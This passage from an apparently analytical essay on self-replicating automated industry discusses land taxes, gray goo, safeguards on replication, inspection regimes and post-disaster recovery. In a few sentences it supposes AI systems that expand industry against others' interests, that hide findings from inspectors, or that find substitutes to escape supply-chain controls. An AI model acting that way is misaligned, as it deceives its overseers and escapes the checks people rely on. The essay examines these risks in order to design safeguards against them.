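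People who owned land would become rich enough to afford food at the higher price, but people who owned nothing and had lost their jobs to machines would be in danger. Taxing land and sharing the money equally would protect them, as long as the number of people entitled to a share didn't rise too fast.

Shulman sees a problem with sharing tax revenue equally if AI systems also receive payments. Suppose a tax raises $80 trillion a year, or $10,000 for each of 8 billion people. If AI systems qualify for the same payment and cost $100 a year to run, making more of them is profitable until there are about 800 billion recipients, each getting $100, which is too little for a person to live on. Shulman's possible remedies include requiring anyone who creates a new mind to give it a minimum amount of wealth first. Countries could also keep their resources separate, so that one could fill its land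 with machines without reducing its neighbour's income.

Secure ownership would not solve the problem of waste heat, because a reactor's owner gets all its electricity while the whole planet shares the warming. Beyond a certain size, industry would need an international limit on the heat it adds, and each country would gain by breaking that limit. Ordinary laws could still largely prevent crowding out, if people keep enough power to enforce them.

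### Gray goo and deliberate misuse

The best-known fear about self-replicating machines concerns very small ones. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined a machine of about a billion atoms, far too small to see, that copies itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there would be 68 billion. With enough raw materials they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but they would run out long before then. He used the name "gray goo" for such machines that escape and consume all living things.

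In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), Robert Freitas calculated how fast self-replicating machines could consume all life on Earth. He assumed that turning living matter into machines takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Machines that worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4 °C would need about 20 months. Faster machines would warm the Earth more and be easier to detect.

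A rough check supports Freitas. The dry mass of all life on Earth is about 10¹⁵ kilograms, so converting it into machines would release 10²³ joules. Over 20 months, that is about 1,900 terawatts, around 100 times present energy use and enough to eventually warm the planet by about 3 °C. Freitas concluded that careful monitoring could detect such machines in time to stop them. But if they multiplied exponentially, they would do most of the damage in their last few doublings, so monitors would have to find them while there were still very few.

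Drexler later regretted the term "gray goo". In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that nobody needs free-moving replicators, because small factories with machines fixed in place would be simpler and more efficient. Such a factory stops when its owner stops supplying it. Somebody could still build gray goo as a weapon, and Drexler considers arms control a far more serious issue than accidents.

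His later view applies even better to an industry of mines and steelworks. An out-of-control robot can't make another robot without working mines, smelters and chip plants, so runaway growth would require the whole network to malfunction in the same way. But the network's owners can make it grow without limit by ordering it to. The more realistic danger is therefore that people, or the AI systems in charge, deliberately expand industry and ignore the harm to others.

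### Safeguards and their costs

Most safeguards on self-replication leave the industry unable to make something it needs. One is to make an essential part, such as a control chip, only in another country. An industry that loses a fifth of its chips each year and has one year's replacements in storage could grow by less than a fifth before its stock ran out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that no single country controls them all. Shulman sees the concentrated supply chain mainly as a chance to regulate AI before it becomes dangerous, because a few governments can control the chain.

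The drawback of this safeguard is that whoever makes the part can blackmail everyone who needs it. Customers therefore have a strong reason to hoard chips and develop their own plants, even if those plants are worse. The safeguard is likely to work for some years but not permanently, and an advanced AI could shorten that time by finding a substitute for the part.

Designers could also build machines that don't store their own instructions. Ralph Merkle, who wrote the survey of replicating machines with Freitas, has proposed a "broadcast architecture", in which machines receive instructions from a central transmitter and stop when it stops transmitting. Forethought's note describes a similar design, in which replicators wait for outside orders. This would be cheap and should work well against accidents. But anyone who captured the transmitter would control every machine, and if it broke, they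 would all stop at once. In Forethought's version the orders come from AI systems, so the design offers no protection against those systems.

A third kind of limit would be built into each replicator. The machine might stop copying after 20 generations, when one machine would have become about a million, or switch to other work when conditions changed. The owner would have to choose the limit in advance and might set it too low for an emergency. A single faulty copy could also defeat the limit. If the limit failed in one machine in a billion and that machine kept doubling, it would have a billion descendants after 30 doublings, or a month at one doubling a day. An industry of many different machines is safer in this respect, because a single faulty robot cannot reproduce on its own.

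Inspectors could instead watch the mines and power stations. A hidden industry using one megawatt would need ten doublings to reach one gigawatt, the output of a large power station. At a doubling time of 1.2 years, that would take 12 years, and satellites could probably detect the construction well before the end. At the 16-day doubling time Binder calculates for his solar power system, it would take less than six months, so inspections would have to be almost continuous. Countries would also have to let foreign inspectors see where their resources and energy go, including in military plants.

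Inspection is the safeguard most likely to work because it doesn't rely on the machines' own software. It still fails if a powerful state refuses to cooperate, or if the inspectors rely on AI systems that hide their findings. The other safeguards are useful additions, but a capable AI or a determined government would soon overcome them.

### A society that can rebuild

Safeguards that stop an industry from growing without permission may also stop it from recovering after a disaster. For example, if a war destroyed the only plant that made a vital chip, nobody could rebuild quickly. This matters because fast recovery could be one of the greatest benefits of automated industry for people.

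Suppose an earthquake or a solar storm destroys 90 per cent of a country's industry but leaves most of its people alive. At 7 per cent a year, the rate that West Germany and Japan achieved after 1945, industry would take 33 years to recover, and the country would lose the equivalent of 20 years of output. Self-replicating industry growing at 0.59 per year would recover in four years, and the country would lose about 2.4 years of output. If people used part of the output and growth fell to 0.32, recovery would take seven years and the loss would be about 4.4 years of output. At either of these faster rates, children would grow up in a rebuilt country instead of spending their working lives rebuilding it.

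Fast growth would also let people prepare more thoroughly. Binder thinks everyone in the world could have the living standard of a wealthy American within about ten years of full automation. A society that rich could easily store several years of food, build shelters and protect its power grid. These measures would save lives even if the machines failed.

It could also keep seeds in several places. If five sites each had a 70 per cent chance of surviving a war independently of the others, the probability of losing all five would be 0.2 per cent. The sites would need different software so that one fault couldn't disable them all. If a thousandth of American industry were enough for one complete seed, five would cost about $170 billion, or roughly half a per cent of the country's yearly output. Nobody has shown that a seed this small would be complete. Governments could find out by running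 one alone for a few years, but rivals might see the test as preparation for war.

Someone would also have to decide who may start a seed. A seed that only a national government could start would be useless if that government were gone, but a small armed group could take over one that anyone could start. A reasonable compromise would be to give keys to many towns and require several keys to start a seed. The seeds could hold only enough sealed spare chips for one recovery, so the supplier would still control further growth.

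Resilience would also change deterrence, because a country that could rebuild as quickly as its enemy would be much harder to blackmail. But if both sides would lose only six years of output in a war, both might accept a risk of war of up to 33 per cent, and war could become more likely. Governments would also have to consider deaths, which the table leaves out.

People would therefore need protection as much as factories do. Even at a growth rate of 0.59 per year, industry reduced to a tenth of its original size would recover to only 18 per cent of that size after a year. During that year, survivors would depend on stored food, clean water and farms that people could still run by hand. If a country let all its human skills disappear because its machines could rebuild anything, too few people might survive to benefit from the rebuilding.
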